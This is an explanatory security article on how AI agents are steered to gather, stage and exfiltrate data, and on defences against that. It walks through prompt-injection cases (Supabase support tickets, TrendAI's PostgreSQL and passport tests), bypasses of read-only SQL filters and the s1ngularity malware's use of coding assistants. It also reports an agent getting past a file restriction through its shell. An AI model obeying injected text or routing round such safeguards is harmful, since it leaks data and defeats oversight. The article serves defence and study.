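# How AI agents are used to collect and stage sensitive data for theft

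## Collection, staging and the reach of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Tools are functions such as querying a database, reading a file or sending an email. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, document stores and customer records so that employees can ask for things in ordinary language. A thief who can steer such an agent can use the same connections to find sensitive data, gather it and put it where it is ready to be taken, often without breaking into anything else.

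Intruders collected and staged data by hand or with scripts long before language models existed, so most of the vocabulary comes from older work on computer intrusions. It still fits fairly well, though less so for some of what agents do.

### From access to exfiltration

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders have done in real attacks, sorted by purpose. An intruder gains access to a system, explores it and perhaps obtains better credentials. The next step is collection, which MITRE defines as gathering data of interest to the intruder's goal. Exfiltration usually follows, in which the intruder moves the data to a place they control. Some intruders first use the data to learn more about the network they have entered.

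The search falls under MITRE's *Data from Local System* (2017), which covers file systems, configuration files, local databases and the memory of running programs. A separate entry covers shared repositories, where business agents do much of their reading. These include SharePoint sites, code stores, chat applications and customer relationship management (CRM) software.

Staging means putting collected data in one place or form, ready to be moved out. According to MITRE's *Data Staged* (2017), this lets attackers make fewer connections to their server, which attracts less notice. The criminal group Scattered Spider has staged data in a central database. In a cloud network, an intruder may create a new virtual machine just to hold the data. Attackers often pack the data next, as MITRE's *Archive Collected Data* (2020) describes. Compression shrinks the transfer, and encryption hides the contents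 from a defender who inspects the traffic.

Staging is hard to prevent because it abuses ordinary system features such as copying files. MITRE instead suggests watching for signs of it, for example sensitive files appearing in a temporary folder shortly before a compression program runs.

Attackers can also use an agent's tools to send data out. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in ATLAS, MITRE's sister catalogue for attacks on AI systems, describes how any tool that can write can be used this way. The attacker has the agent put the sensitive material in the tool's input, such as the body of an email, the text of a document, a field in a CRM record or even a generated image, and the transfer looks like a legitimate action to an observer.

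The older categories fit AI agents less well. An agent that has read forty customer records holds all forty in its working text. That text is a central location by any reasonable reading of the definition, yet the agent need not write a new file to any disk, and it can send all the records in its next tool call. A defender watching temporary folders for archives would see nothing. Intruders do still use agents to stage data in files. MITRE records that in a September 2025 campaign, intruders had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write extracted data into structured text files on local systems before exfiltrating it.

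### How an agent works

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop of six steps. The agent receives its developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may fetch background documents, and it may reason about a plan. It then generates a tool call, made up of the tool's name and parameters. The surrounding software executes the call. The result joins the context, the running text that the model reads before it produces anything, and the loop begins again.

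Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find out when the photocopier lease ends and to set a reminder a month before. The model generates a call to the file-search tool. The software runs the search and adds a list of three documents to the context. The model then generates a call to open the most likely one, which adds all eleven pages of the lease to the context, including the clause with the end date. Next, the model generates a call to the calendar tool, with the date one month before the lease ends as a parameter.

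Nobody told the agent in advance which document to open. The result of each call determined the next, which makes agents useful for loosely specified work. But the leasing company wrote the lease, and the agent now reads that text together with the manager's request. Wang and colleagues point out that although separators mark off the different inputs, the model processes them as a single sequence, with no barrier between text it should obey and text it should only read. If the lease contained a sentence addressed to the agent, that sentence might influence the next call.

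In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This weakness is hard to separate from the product because people want a model to follow instructions written in plain language. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds that the outcome varies between runs, so a defence that worked once gives limited assurance that it will work again.

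### How agents come to read so much

The photocopier task needed one folder and a calendar. Real agents can often read far more, for reasons that are mostly mundane.

Many agents work under a delegated identity, so once the user signs in, the agent can open whatever that user can open. Most employees have access to many files they never look at, such as old project folders or a salary spreadsheet that somebody once shared with the whole company. A search tool will return that spreadsheet in a second, even though a person is unlikely to stumble on it.

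Other agents use a shared service account, which belongs to the software and serves every user. Its permissions tend to grow to cover everything those users might need. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* warns that someone with ordinary access to the agent may therefore collect data they could not reach directly. In a passage on how intruders move through a network, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) says that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

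Tokens widen an agent's reach further. A token is a string of characters that shows a service that the agent is allowed to use it. Developers in a hurry often choose a token that covers every repository or the whole mailbox, because it is sure to work.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data through small servers, or connectors, which users add one at a time, each for a sensible purpose. Willison objects that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, so the vendor of any single tool cannot protect against the combination. Even one connector may expose a great deal. According to Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the ATLAS entries for agents, a connected document store can include most of an organisation's internal documents.

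The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. This is awkward to apply to a general assistant, which has no fixed task. Its owner must either guess what people will ask or grant enough access for most possible requests.

Wide access turns the agent into what security engineers call a confused deputy: a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A user named a billing file as the destination for a compiler's output, and the compiler, which had permission to write to that file, overwrote it. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park sketches a modern version in which a company finds its database's login tokens in a public comment thread. The company's agent posted them there through its own service account and approved tools,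 and the audit log shows only routine operations.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that theft becomes easy when an agent combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Permission to read is harmless in many settings. For example, an agent that can open the payroll folder poses little danger to the data if it takes in no text from strangers and cannot send anything out.

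The theft requires untrusted content, private data and an outbound channel, and removing any one of them prevents it. Without untrusted content, only the user gives the agent instructions, and without private data, there is nothing worth stealing. Without an outbound channel, an injected instruction can still make the agent read the payroll, give a bad answer or damage something, but the salaries do not reach the attacker.

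An agent can easily end up with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A tool that reads email supplies the first two, since any stranger can write to the inbox. Willison cites GitHub's official MCP server, which supplied all three by itself because it could read public issues that anyone might file, read private code, and publish changes that others could see. Some ways of sending data out are also easy to overlook. Loading an image from a web address, for example, sends that address to a server, and the address can contain data.

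The obvious defence is a destination allow-list, a fixed list of the only places to which an agent may send data, but how well it works depends on its details. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had such a list when it launched in January 2026. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* recounts that the security firm PromptArmor noticed Anthropic's own programming interface on the list. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent upload a user's files through this permitted destination to an attacker's Anthropic account.

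Even so, Willison thinks the outbound channel is generally the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound requests by fixed rules and does not try to keep injections out of what the model reads. Willison is much more sceptical of products that try to recognise malicious text, because an attacker can keep rewording it until it gets through.

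Newer evidence points the other way. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which automatic checks replace the user's approval of each action. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios against three Claude models, and none succeeded. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any such mode could catch a malicious software package that arrives as part of a project's normal setup. Some caution about the number also seems right, because even 720 fully independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and repeated attempts at the same 72 scenarios are somewhat weaker evidence. The result does show that susceptibility to injection depends heavily on the model and on the checks around it.

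Other controls act on different parts of the trifecta. Row-level security narrows access to private data with database rules that set which rows each account may read. Data-loss prevention (DLP) recognises sensitive data and blocks or records its use or movement, often using sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on a document or email. Information-flow control tracks where data came from to decide where it may go.

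### Who steers the agent

The trifecta describes an attack on somebody else's agent, but intruders can also use their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the September 2025 operation mentioned above, in which intruders ran Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Because the attackers were the agent's users, they did not need to hide instructions in a document. They were limited by the credentials the agent could obtain and by the model's safeguards, which they had to get around. This method has since spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published in October, describes intruders using agent frameworks in highly automated intrusions. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA has issued guidance on defending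 against them, and that Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts.

With indirect prompt injection, the attacker may never log in to the victim's systems. They send an email, file a support ticket or publish a web page, and wait for an agent with useful permissions to read it. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* explains that an attacker who discovers the agent's list of tools learns which data sources it can reach and how data might leave. Only part of the large academic literature on injection is about theft. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 used indirect injection, and only four were mainly about breaching confidentiality. Thirty aimed to make the model do or conclude something else, though Wang and colleagues note that data theft increasingly relies on the same hijacking.

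Malware on a developer's computer can also start the coding assistant already installed there and ask it to search for sensitive data. The assistant runs under the developer's account, so it can generally read what the developer can read. The malware's author does not have to write the search code, and the file reads come from a program the developer installed on purpose.

Finally, an attacker can tamper with the agent's parts. MITRE distinguishes a tool that is itself malicious from a poisoned tool that alters the inputs or destination of a different, legitimate one. With a poisoned tool, the victim may use the legitimate tool normally and still send data to the wrong place. An attacker can also tamper with the documents an agent retrieves or the data used to train its model, both of which Wang and colleagues count as only partially trusted.

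### What an agent adds to a script

Automated collection predates AI agents, and the older tools were simple. According to MITRE, the BADNEWS malware searched victims' drives for files with six extensions, all common document types. InvisibleFerret was slightly more selective. MITRE reports that its script skipped a list of excluded files and looked for names containing words such as "wallet" and "password". Each program found what its author had anticipated. A search by name would miss a password in a file called "notes_old", and most such scripts would fail on a database with unfamiliar table names.

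An agent can read a database's schema, the layout of its tables and columns, and infer what the tables contain. In a German company's database, a table called KD_STAMM probably holds the customer master records. A capable model will recognise the abbreviation, while a search for "customer" would miss the table. The agent can then sample a few rows to check its guess and judge which columns are worth taking. MITRE records that in the 2025 campaign, Claude Code queried internal databases to identify proprietary information and went through tables of user accounts to find accounts with high privileges.

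An agent can also get past obstacles that nobody planned for. In November 2025 PromptArmor demonstrated a prompt injection against Antigravity, Google's coding environment. The agent's file-reading tools could not open a credentials file because the project's settings excluded it. As Willison recounts, the agent then read the file with its command-line tool, to which the restriction did not apply. A fixed script would have stopped there unless its author had foreseen the restriction.

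This flexibility also makes an agent less predictable for the attacker. A script does the same thing every time, whereas a model may refuse a request in one wording and comply in another, or misjudge what it has found. According to MITRE, the operators of the 2025 campaign reviewed a summary report of the collected data and approved it before exfiltration. The agent's effect on the skill an intruder needs probably matters more than this unpredictability. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares a year of Anthropic's misuse investigations with the ATT&CK catalogue. The patterns it reports challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques is a good indicator of how dangerous they are. This is roughly what one would expect if agents now supply much of that sophistication and range.

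## A support ticket that empties a customer database

Anyone can send text to a support desk. When a customer fills in a form, the form adds a row to a database, and an agent later reads that row using permissions that usually go far beyond the customer's. In mid-2025, the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack that exploits this gap in permissions on a popular database service. In 2026, Trend Micro showed that a read-only setting does not necessarily close the gap.

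### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for application developers. Programs query these databases in a language called SQL. Supabase also publishes an MCP server that lets an agent list a project's tables and run SQL on them.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes an attack that General Analysis demonstrated using Supabase MCP. The attacker could file a support ticket but had no other access. Part of the ticket addressed the company's coding assistant and told it to copy a private table into the conversation. The ticket was stored as a row in a table and had no effect until a developer opened Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and asked for the latest tickets. The agent fetched them and treated the passage as an instruction, an ordinary case of indirect prompt injection. It read a table named integration_tokens,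 which held secret access tokens, and wrote the contents into support_messages, the table that stores the conversation shown to the customer. The attacker could then collect the tokens from the ticket page.

A customer could not have read that table directly. Row-level security typically shows customers only the rows that carry their own customer number. But the agent connected through an account called service_role, which is exempt from all such rules. Such accounts exist for trusted server programs that need to work across all customers. The exemption is reasonable for a fixed program, but the agent had it while reading text written by strangers.

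Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) later disputed the claim that the company's MCP server bypasses row-level security. It states that the rules remain fully enforced, although the server may operate at a higher privilege, as it did in this case. Both descriptions are accurate, because the database applied its rules correctly and those rules gave service_role access to everything.

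The agent staged and delivered the tokens in a single step by writing them into the ticket thread, which the attacker could already read. A defender had no time to find the staged data before it left. An allow-list of network destinations would not have stopped the theft, because the agent did not need to contact an unfamiliar server. One MCP server supplied the whole lethal trifecta, with permission to add a row serving as the outbound channel.

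The damage could also spread beyond the database. Integration tokens typically grant access to other services, such as a payment processor or a mailing system, so anyone with a copy may be able to read data the agent never touched.

This was a constructed scenario, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. In its September 2025 response, Supabase said it knew of no customer who had lost data through MCP. It also pointed out that most MCP clients, including Cursor, ask the user to approve each tool call. With that setting on, the developer would have had to approve both the read of the token table and the write to the ticket. This makes the attack harder, but a developer who has approved thirty harmless queries in a morning may not check the next one carefully. Supabase warned about this fatigue and about clients that don't display the full call.

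### What Supabase changed

Supabase had first tried wrapping query results in a warning that told the model not to follow commands found in the data. Its engineers tested this on weaker models, which are easier to fool. They also experimented with classifiers, which are models meant to detect dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures lowered the risk without removing it, and told users never to connect an agent directly to production data, a business's live records.

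This advice was sound but hard to follow for the people most at risk. Supabase acknowledged that many of its newer users, who build software largely by describing it to an AI, have no separate test database and work directly on the live one. They also have no security team to object. On 3 October, Supabase (2025) launched a hosted version of the server that let users connect an agent by pasting in one web address, and it repeated the warning against using production data.

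Supabase has since softened its warning. In May 2026, it still said in its documentation that the server was only for development and testing. By November, it allowed connections to a production project if the task required evidence from production and the user limited the agent to that project, turned on read-only mode, restricted the agent's tools and asked for only the data the task needed. Supabase probably made the change because people now want agents to look after live systems. In September, Supabase (2026) introduced ready-made prompts for agents that monitor a project, which they cannot do with test data.

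Supabase also introduced finer access controls over the same period. Until August 2026, a personal access token carried all the permissions of its owner's account, across every project. That month Supabase began offering narrower tokens to a small group, but they did not yet work with the MCP server, so anyone who connected an agent by token still had to create a broad one (Supabase, 2026). In October it made the narrower tokens available to everyone and extended them to the MCP server. *Enterprise-managed auth for the Supabase MCP server* (Kilic and gregnr, 2026) describes another control, introduced for large companies in August, that lets administrators centrally grant and revoke Claude's access to Supabase within each employee's existing permissions.

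These changes would reduce the damage from a malicious ticket, mostly by confining it to one project, but they do less to limit the damage within that project. According to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, a token needs only read permission on the database to use the MCP server's SQL tool. That permission covers both the ticket table and the token table. Old tokens with full access also remain valid, and they cover projects that the owner joins later.

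### Trend Micro's tests on PostgreSQL

Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, published under the name TrendAI, tests a similar support desk with a connection that looks safer. The support agent reads tickets from a PostgreSQL database and answers them in a comments table that customers can see. The same database holds a table of login tokens, session tokens and keys to other services, which the agent's account can read but customers cannot. The agent connects through an MCP server described as read-only, which should let it read the whole database without changing anything.

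The researchers submitted a ticket that resembled an internal process note. The agent read it during its normal round, queried the token table, and wrote every token into the ticket's comments. The theft took two tool calls, the query and the write, and the write should not have been possible.

The server was built from an Anthropic reference version that its maintainers had deprecated in July 2025. Datadog Security Labs published the vulnerability that August, but a packaged copy stayed on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, where it had passed 100,000 downloads. TrendAI reported it to Docker on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the problem two days later and then removed the package. The download figure does not measure how many copies connected a live database to an agent that read text from strangers.

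TrendAI argues that the bug had been dormant because no employee would accidentally type the necessary sequence into a read-only query tool. An agent will compose unusual SQL if a ticket contains persuasive instructions to do so. This argument is convincing, and it affects how companies should rank unfixed bugs. Once an agent with a trusted insider's access reads customers' messages, any customer can reach a flaw that only the insider could trigger before.

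A real company would have to give an agent that answers customers some legitimate way to post its answers. The attacker could then use that channel without exploiting a bug.

TrendAI's other two tests gave the agent permission to write to the database from the start. In one, a ticket caused an agent to encrypt every customer's email address using the database's encryption functions. This was sabotage rather than theft, and it worked with six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. A timer started the agent, so no person was watching. The other test involved identity checks at a bank. A customer uploads a passport image, software converts it to text, and an agent copies the name, date of birth and other details into a database. Hidden text in the attacker's passport image caused the agent to read other customers' recent records and put them in the "authority" field of the attacker's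 record. The website then showed that record to the attacker for confirmation.

In the passport test, as in the ticket attacks, the agent moved data from rows the attacker could not see into one the attacker could. Any record that an outsider can view and an agent can fill in may let an attacker both stage data and retrieve it.

TrendAI ran the passport attack 2,600 times, trying 200 different texts on each of 13 models. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one text. Because a single successful text was enough for a model to count, this result doesn't show how often the attack typically succeeds. The models that TrendAI names in the encryption test are also well behind those now on sale, which probably refuse more often. TrendAI accepts that newer models may do better against particular wordings but argues that the design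 is at fault, because the agent has far more access than the person whose document it reads. That gap exists whatever the model, but it is much harder to exploit if the model almost never follows injected text.

### Where to put a read-only limit

The server in the first test enforced its limit by opening a read-only transaction and passing the agent's SQL into it. A transaction is a group of database operations that succeed or fail together. When a program declares one read-only, PostgreSQL rejects any change until that transaction ends.

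The server's weakness was that it passed the agent's text to PostgreSQL as a single block without checking it. PostgreSQL accepts several statements in one block and runs them in order, so a block could end the read-only transaction and start an ordinary one, in which changes were allowed. The database behaved correctly, because the read-only restriction applied only to the first transaction.

An administrator can instead limit the database account itself, giving it permission to read certain tables and change none. PostgreSQL checks those permissions for every statement, regardless of the transaction or how the agent phrases the statement. Only an administrator or the table's owner could remove the limit by granting new permissions, and the agent is neither. In the ticket attack, this limit would have caused the second call to return an error.

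Supabase takes this approach in its read-only mode, which runs the agent's SQL as a read-only PostgreSQL user and switches off the server's other tools that make changes. This would have blocked the route by which data left in the General Analysis scenario. Read-only mode is optional, though, and unless a separate setting limits it to one project, the server can reach every project in the organisation.

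Account limits can also be set up incorrectly. Some administrators create a "read-only" account that only starts in read-only mode, which a session can switch off. A stored function may also run with its owner's permissions, so an account without write access might still change data by calling it. Administrators can avoid these mistakes, and can check for them by logging in as the agent and trying to change something.

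Other tool servers have had similar failures. Callahan's *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* reports a 2026 flaw in a server that combined read-only transactions with a list of permitted SQL. The flaw bypassed both protections and received a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. *CVE-2026-85787* describes a bypass of the read-only filter in a PostgreSQL tool server from AWS Labs, part of Amazon's cloud business. The filter relied on an incomplete list of forbidden operations, and AWS Labs fixed it in June 2026. SQL offers many ways to achieve the same effect, so anyone who writes a filter outside the database has to anticipate all of them, whereas the database already has to work out what each statement does in order to run it.

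### Why read-only access still permits theft

A read-only account does not by itself prevent data theft, because a thief only needs a copy. Even if the read-only limit is perfectly enforced, an agent can read every token or customer record the account has access to. If the agent can also send email, open a web page or post an answer through the support software, it can send the data out that way. The database does not control those tools and may not record their use.

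Read-only mode addresses many users' main worry, which is that an agent will delete or alter their data. Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even in this mode, because the agent can still be led to reveal what it reads. Willison called the remaining risk enormous and urged Supabase to say so more plainly in its documentation.

The network company Akamai found an extreme version of this problem in an MCP server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database. The server checked only that each query began with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data. Anyone who could reach the server could read any table, including people who had never logged in if the server was open to the internet. The check distinguished reads from writes, but a company protecting customer records mostly needs to know which records a query will return.

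Read-only database access is still worth having. It prevents sabotage, and it stops the agent from sending data out if the database is the only place it can write. But a support agent that answers customers can usually write elsewhere, such as in its replies.

### Permissions that limit what an agent can read

The most useful first step is to give each task its own database account. An agent that sorts tickets by urgency only needs to read tickets and set one field. If its account has no permission on the token table, the attacks by General Analysis and TrendAI fail when the agent tries to read that table, before it has any tokens to send out. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* applies this idea to the General Analysis scenario by giving different job roles different table permissions. Tansive's software blocked the attack when the developer replayed it.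 The drawback is extra administration, since ten tasks need ten accounts and somebody must update them when the tasks change.

Separate accounts do not help when the sensitive rows and the necessary ones share a table. An agent that answers questions about a customer's orders must read the orders table, which also contains other customers' orders. Park observes that role-based access control, the usual way of assigning permissions by job, restricts which tables an agent can access but not which rows. Row-level security fills this gap if the agent's account is subject to it. The surrounding software must then give the database the identity of the customer being served, in a form that the agent cannot alter. If the agent can run any SQL and the customer number is an ordinary session setting, an injected instruction might make the agent change the number and read another customer's rows. One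 remedy is to have the agent act with the customer's own signed login, so that it can see only what the customer could see. Supabase offers a second, more limited MCP server that connects an application's own users in this way.

Row rules are easy to get subtly wrong. In April 2026 Supabase added a tester that lets a developer run a query as any account and see which rules apply. Running a query as the agent's account would have immediately shown that service_role is exempt from the rules.

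A restricted view limits the columns an agent can read as well as the rows. A view is a stored query that looks like a table. An administrator might create one that contains only the order number, date and delivery status of recent orders, and give the agent access to the view but not to the underlying table. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads the underlying table with the view owner's permissions, so a carelessly configured view can expose rows that the row-level rules would have hidden.

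Some tasks need only part of a sensitive value. For example, a support agent can confirm which payment card a customer used from the last four digits. A masked column supplies those digits and replaces the rest, so the agent never receives the full number and cannot leak it. This protection is strong for the columns it covers, but somebody has to decide in advance which columns are sensitive, and card numbers and passwords often turn up unexpectedly in free-text notes.

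The remaining control is to require approval for writes, and its value depends on what the person approving can see. A support worker who sees the complete reply before it goes out will probably notice a list of forty access tokens, but may learn nothing from a prompt that shows only that the agent wants to update a ticket. Supabase's server now requests confirmation when it detects destructive SQL. Adding a comment to a ticket destroys nothing, so this check may well miss the write that the theft depended on. Supabase also warns that some clients can answer these requests automatically. For agents that run unattended, it recommends approving only read-only tools in advance and having the agent report any changes that seem necessary rather than make them.

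### A row limit, worked through

A row limit caps how much an agent can read while it handles one task. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a company has a table of 200,000 customer records, and answering a typical ticket takes 5 of them. Without a limit, one successful injection can copy the whole table in a single session. Now suppose the company caps each session at 50 rows, which leaves ten times the normal need for awkward cases. Copying the table then takes at least

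200,000 ÷ 50 = 4,000 sessions.

The figure of 4,000 sessions is a minimum. If the agent also spends 5 rows of each session on its real work, the attacker gets only 45 and needs 4,445 sessions. If the injection succeeds only one time in ten, the attacker needs about 40,000 attempts at 50 rows per session. A support desk that handles 100 tickets a day would take 40 days to run 4,000 sessions even if every ticket came from the attacker, and somebody would surely notice before then. A cap of 5 rows would raise the minimum to 40,000 sessions, but it would also stop the agent whenever a legitimate ticket needed more than 5 rows.

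These numbers hold only if a session is defined as one ticket. An agent that can reset the count by opening a new database connection has no effective limit. A cap on each call is weaker because the count restarts with every call. Supabase limits each call of its notebook tool, which runs saved queries, to 50 queries and about one megabyte of rows. If each record took up 100 bytes, the 200,000 records would total 20 megabytes, and an agent could fetch them in about 20 calls.

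A cap on returned rows may not prevent a large theft, because SQL can combine many rows into one. A single returned row might contain every email address in the table, and a 50-row cap would count it as one. The company could also cap the volume of data, or it could stop the agent from writing SQL and give it a few fixed functions instead, such as one that returns a given customer's last five orders. Fixed functions are safer but remove much of the flexibility that made people want an agent.

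Even a well-designed row limit does not protect small tables. The token tables in the two ticket attacks might have held only a few dozen rows, in which case a 50-row limit would have let an attacker take them all in one session. Nor does a limit protect a particular person, because an attacker who wants one customer's address needs only one row. If the agent can sort by value, an attacker could also use the 50 rows to take the largest accounts. Row limits defend against bulk copying, but a company needs the narrower permissions described above to protect secrets that do harm even when only one or two are stolen.

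## Malware that used coding assistants to search files

A coding assistant is an AI agent that reads, writes and runs code on a programmer's computer. Malware on that computer can also start the assistant. In August 2025, an attacker's malware used coding assistants to look for sensitive files on the computers of people who had installed Nx, a free tool for building large software projects. Most accounts call the incident s1ngularity, after the name of the public repositories (online project folders) where the stolen data appeared. Because the data was public, several security companies could examine it and count how often the assistants had helped.

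### The poisoned release

Programmers install Nx from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, an account from the Nx team, that Nx is installed about 6 million times a week. OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, includes the maintainers' advisory in its entry *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), with a timeline to the minute.

On 21 August the team added an automatic check on the titles of proposed code changes, but a flaw in the check allowed text in a title to run as a program. Someone pointed this out on X the same evening, and the team withdrew the check the next afternoon. Older branches still contained it, and the team believes the attacker proposed a change to one of them on 24 August. Because the check had permission to write to the project, the attacker could start the team's publishing process and make it send out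 the npm token, which allows its holder to publish new versions.

The attacker published the first malicious version at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time on 26 August. A user reported it at 8:30, a member of the team noticed the report at 9:58, and npm removed the main package at 10:44, after four hours and twelve minutes. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, gives a figure of just over five hours, apparently counting until the maintainers revoked the compromised account's access. Two related packages stayed online for almost twelve hours, until the next morning.

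The malware ran as soon as npm installed the package, and some victims had not knowingly installed it. Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, downloaded the latest version of Nx just to check its version number, so a developer could trigger the malware by opening the editor. The malware shut itself down on Windows. *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025), an analysis by GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked credentials, reports that 85% of the infected systems ran macOS.

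### What ordinary code took and what the assistants looked for

A conventional part of the malware directly copied the machine's environment variables and its GitHub and npm tokens, according to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a follow-up by the cloud security company Wiz. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. The variables and tokens were in known places, so the malware did not need to search for them.

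To find other files, the malware checked whether the machine had any of three command-line AI assistants: Claude Code, Google's Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it started the assistant in a mode that skips approval prompts and instructed it to search the computer and write the location of each promising file to a text file in the temporary folder. The attacker first sought cryptocurrency wallets, keys and files of secrets, but later versions of the malware requested a wider range of text and configuration files. In some requests, the malware instructed the assistant to list the files without opening them.

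The malware then collected files from this inventory and encoded them together with the tokens and environment variables. It used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded everything there as a single file. The encoding hid the contents from a casual glance, but anyone could reverse it.

The malware therefore staged the data twice, first as a list on the victim's disk and then as a package on GitHub. Wiz believes that the attacker chose GitHub to avoid setting up a server that investigators might trace. Developers' computers also contact GitHub constantly, so a destination allow-list would probably have permitted the upload. Monitoring could still catch it. StepSecurity ran one of the malicious versions under its own monitoring product, which flagged the calls to GitHub because installing a package does not normally involve them.

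The upload worked only on machines where the malware obtained a GitHub token. Wiz notes that an unknown number of other machines may have run the malware and saved the collected secrets to disk without sending them anywhere.

### The damage

Wiz found that the first wave exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users. GitGuardian examined 1,079 repositories that contained at least one secret and counted 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of which still worked.

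GitHub took the repositories down, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours later, according to Wiz. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, which cut the figure to about 5%, but attackers had already used some of them. On 28 August they began making victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 82,901 secrets in them, 11,168 of which were valid. A third wave, three days later, exposed over 500 repositories from a single organisation.

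### How well the assistants performed

About half of the victims in Wiz's sample had at least one of the three assistants. Most of these had Claude, while roughly 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. GitGuardian found an assistant on only 33% of systems. It also reported that the malware targeted assistants on 366 systems and that only 95 of those systems (26%) produced the inventory.

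Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the malware's requests, that Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and that Gemini refused less often. The attacker changed the request at least twice in about two hours. One version presented the search as an authorised security test, which Wiz found made refusals more common.

Many failures had more mundane causes, such as Claude accounts that had run out of credit and assistants with login or configuration problems. On some machines Claude's approval-skipping mode needed a confirmation that the user had never given. A default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of the Gemini runs. In many other cases the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files, which the malware then uploaded.

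Wiz concludes that the AI search led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases, but does not say whether that is a share of all victims or only of those with an assistant. Its sample contained a little over 1,000 victims and 250 cases with uploaded files, which suggests it means all victims. If so, the search produced files on up to half of the machines that had an assistant, well above GitGuardian's 26%. The two analyses are hard to reconcile fully, but in both, the search failed at least about as often as it worked.

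The assistants also found little of value. Wiz saw fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets among more than 20,000 uploaded files. The whole attack leaked over 2,000 verified secrets, so the assistants contributed less than about 5%. Most of the secrets they found were for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency, the apparent target of the first request. The GitHub tokens that made the later waves possible came from the conventional part of the malware.

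The malware's design explains much of its poor results. The attacker used the assistants mostly to search for files, and supplied the file names to match in the first request. A few lines of ordinary code could have done the same job more reliably. The attacker made little use of an assistant's ability to judge whether an unfamiliar file's contents matter. Wiz suggests that AI offered flexibility and might help malware avoid detection, but also added more ways to fail. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a current assistant could find if an attacker let it read files properly and it did not refuse.

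### What a coding assistant can read

Operating systems mainly use file permissions to separate users from one another. A coding assistant runs under its user's account, so it can open that user's private keys and saved passwords. Restricting the assistant could have made the Nx malware's search harder, but the malware had the same access and could still have opened the files itself.

Approval prompts are the most familiar restriction. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Reading is mostly exempt, and Anthropic lists commands for finding, searching and displaying files that generally run without a prompt in every mode, because constant interruptions would make the product tiresome. Approval prompts would therefore have allowed much of the Nx search. They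 would probably have stopped the assistant from writing the inventory to a file, since nobody was there to approve it, but an assistant can also list the files in its reply.

The malware started the assistants in modes that skip approval. Anthropic recommends its version only for isolated environments, such as a container (a sealed-off workspace with its own files), where the assistant can do little damage. Approval prompts protect a user from an assistant's mistakes, but they offer little protection from another program running as that user, because whoever starts the assistant can choose the mode. A company can disable the mode in centrally managed settings, which users cannot override, but a freelancer with a personal laptop is unlikely to have done so.

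Folder limits were more useful against this attack, as the Gemini runs showed. Claude Code has an optional setting that requires approval for reads outside the working folders, even in the mode that skips other prompts. With no user to approve those reads, this setting would have largely confined the Nx search to the project. Users can also write rules that deny particular commands. These rules apply in every mode, but whether they work depends on how the assistant writes the command, and Anthropic warns that they do not form a security boundary around a program.

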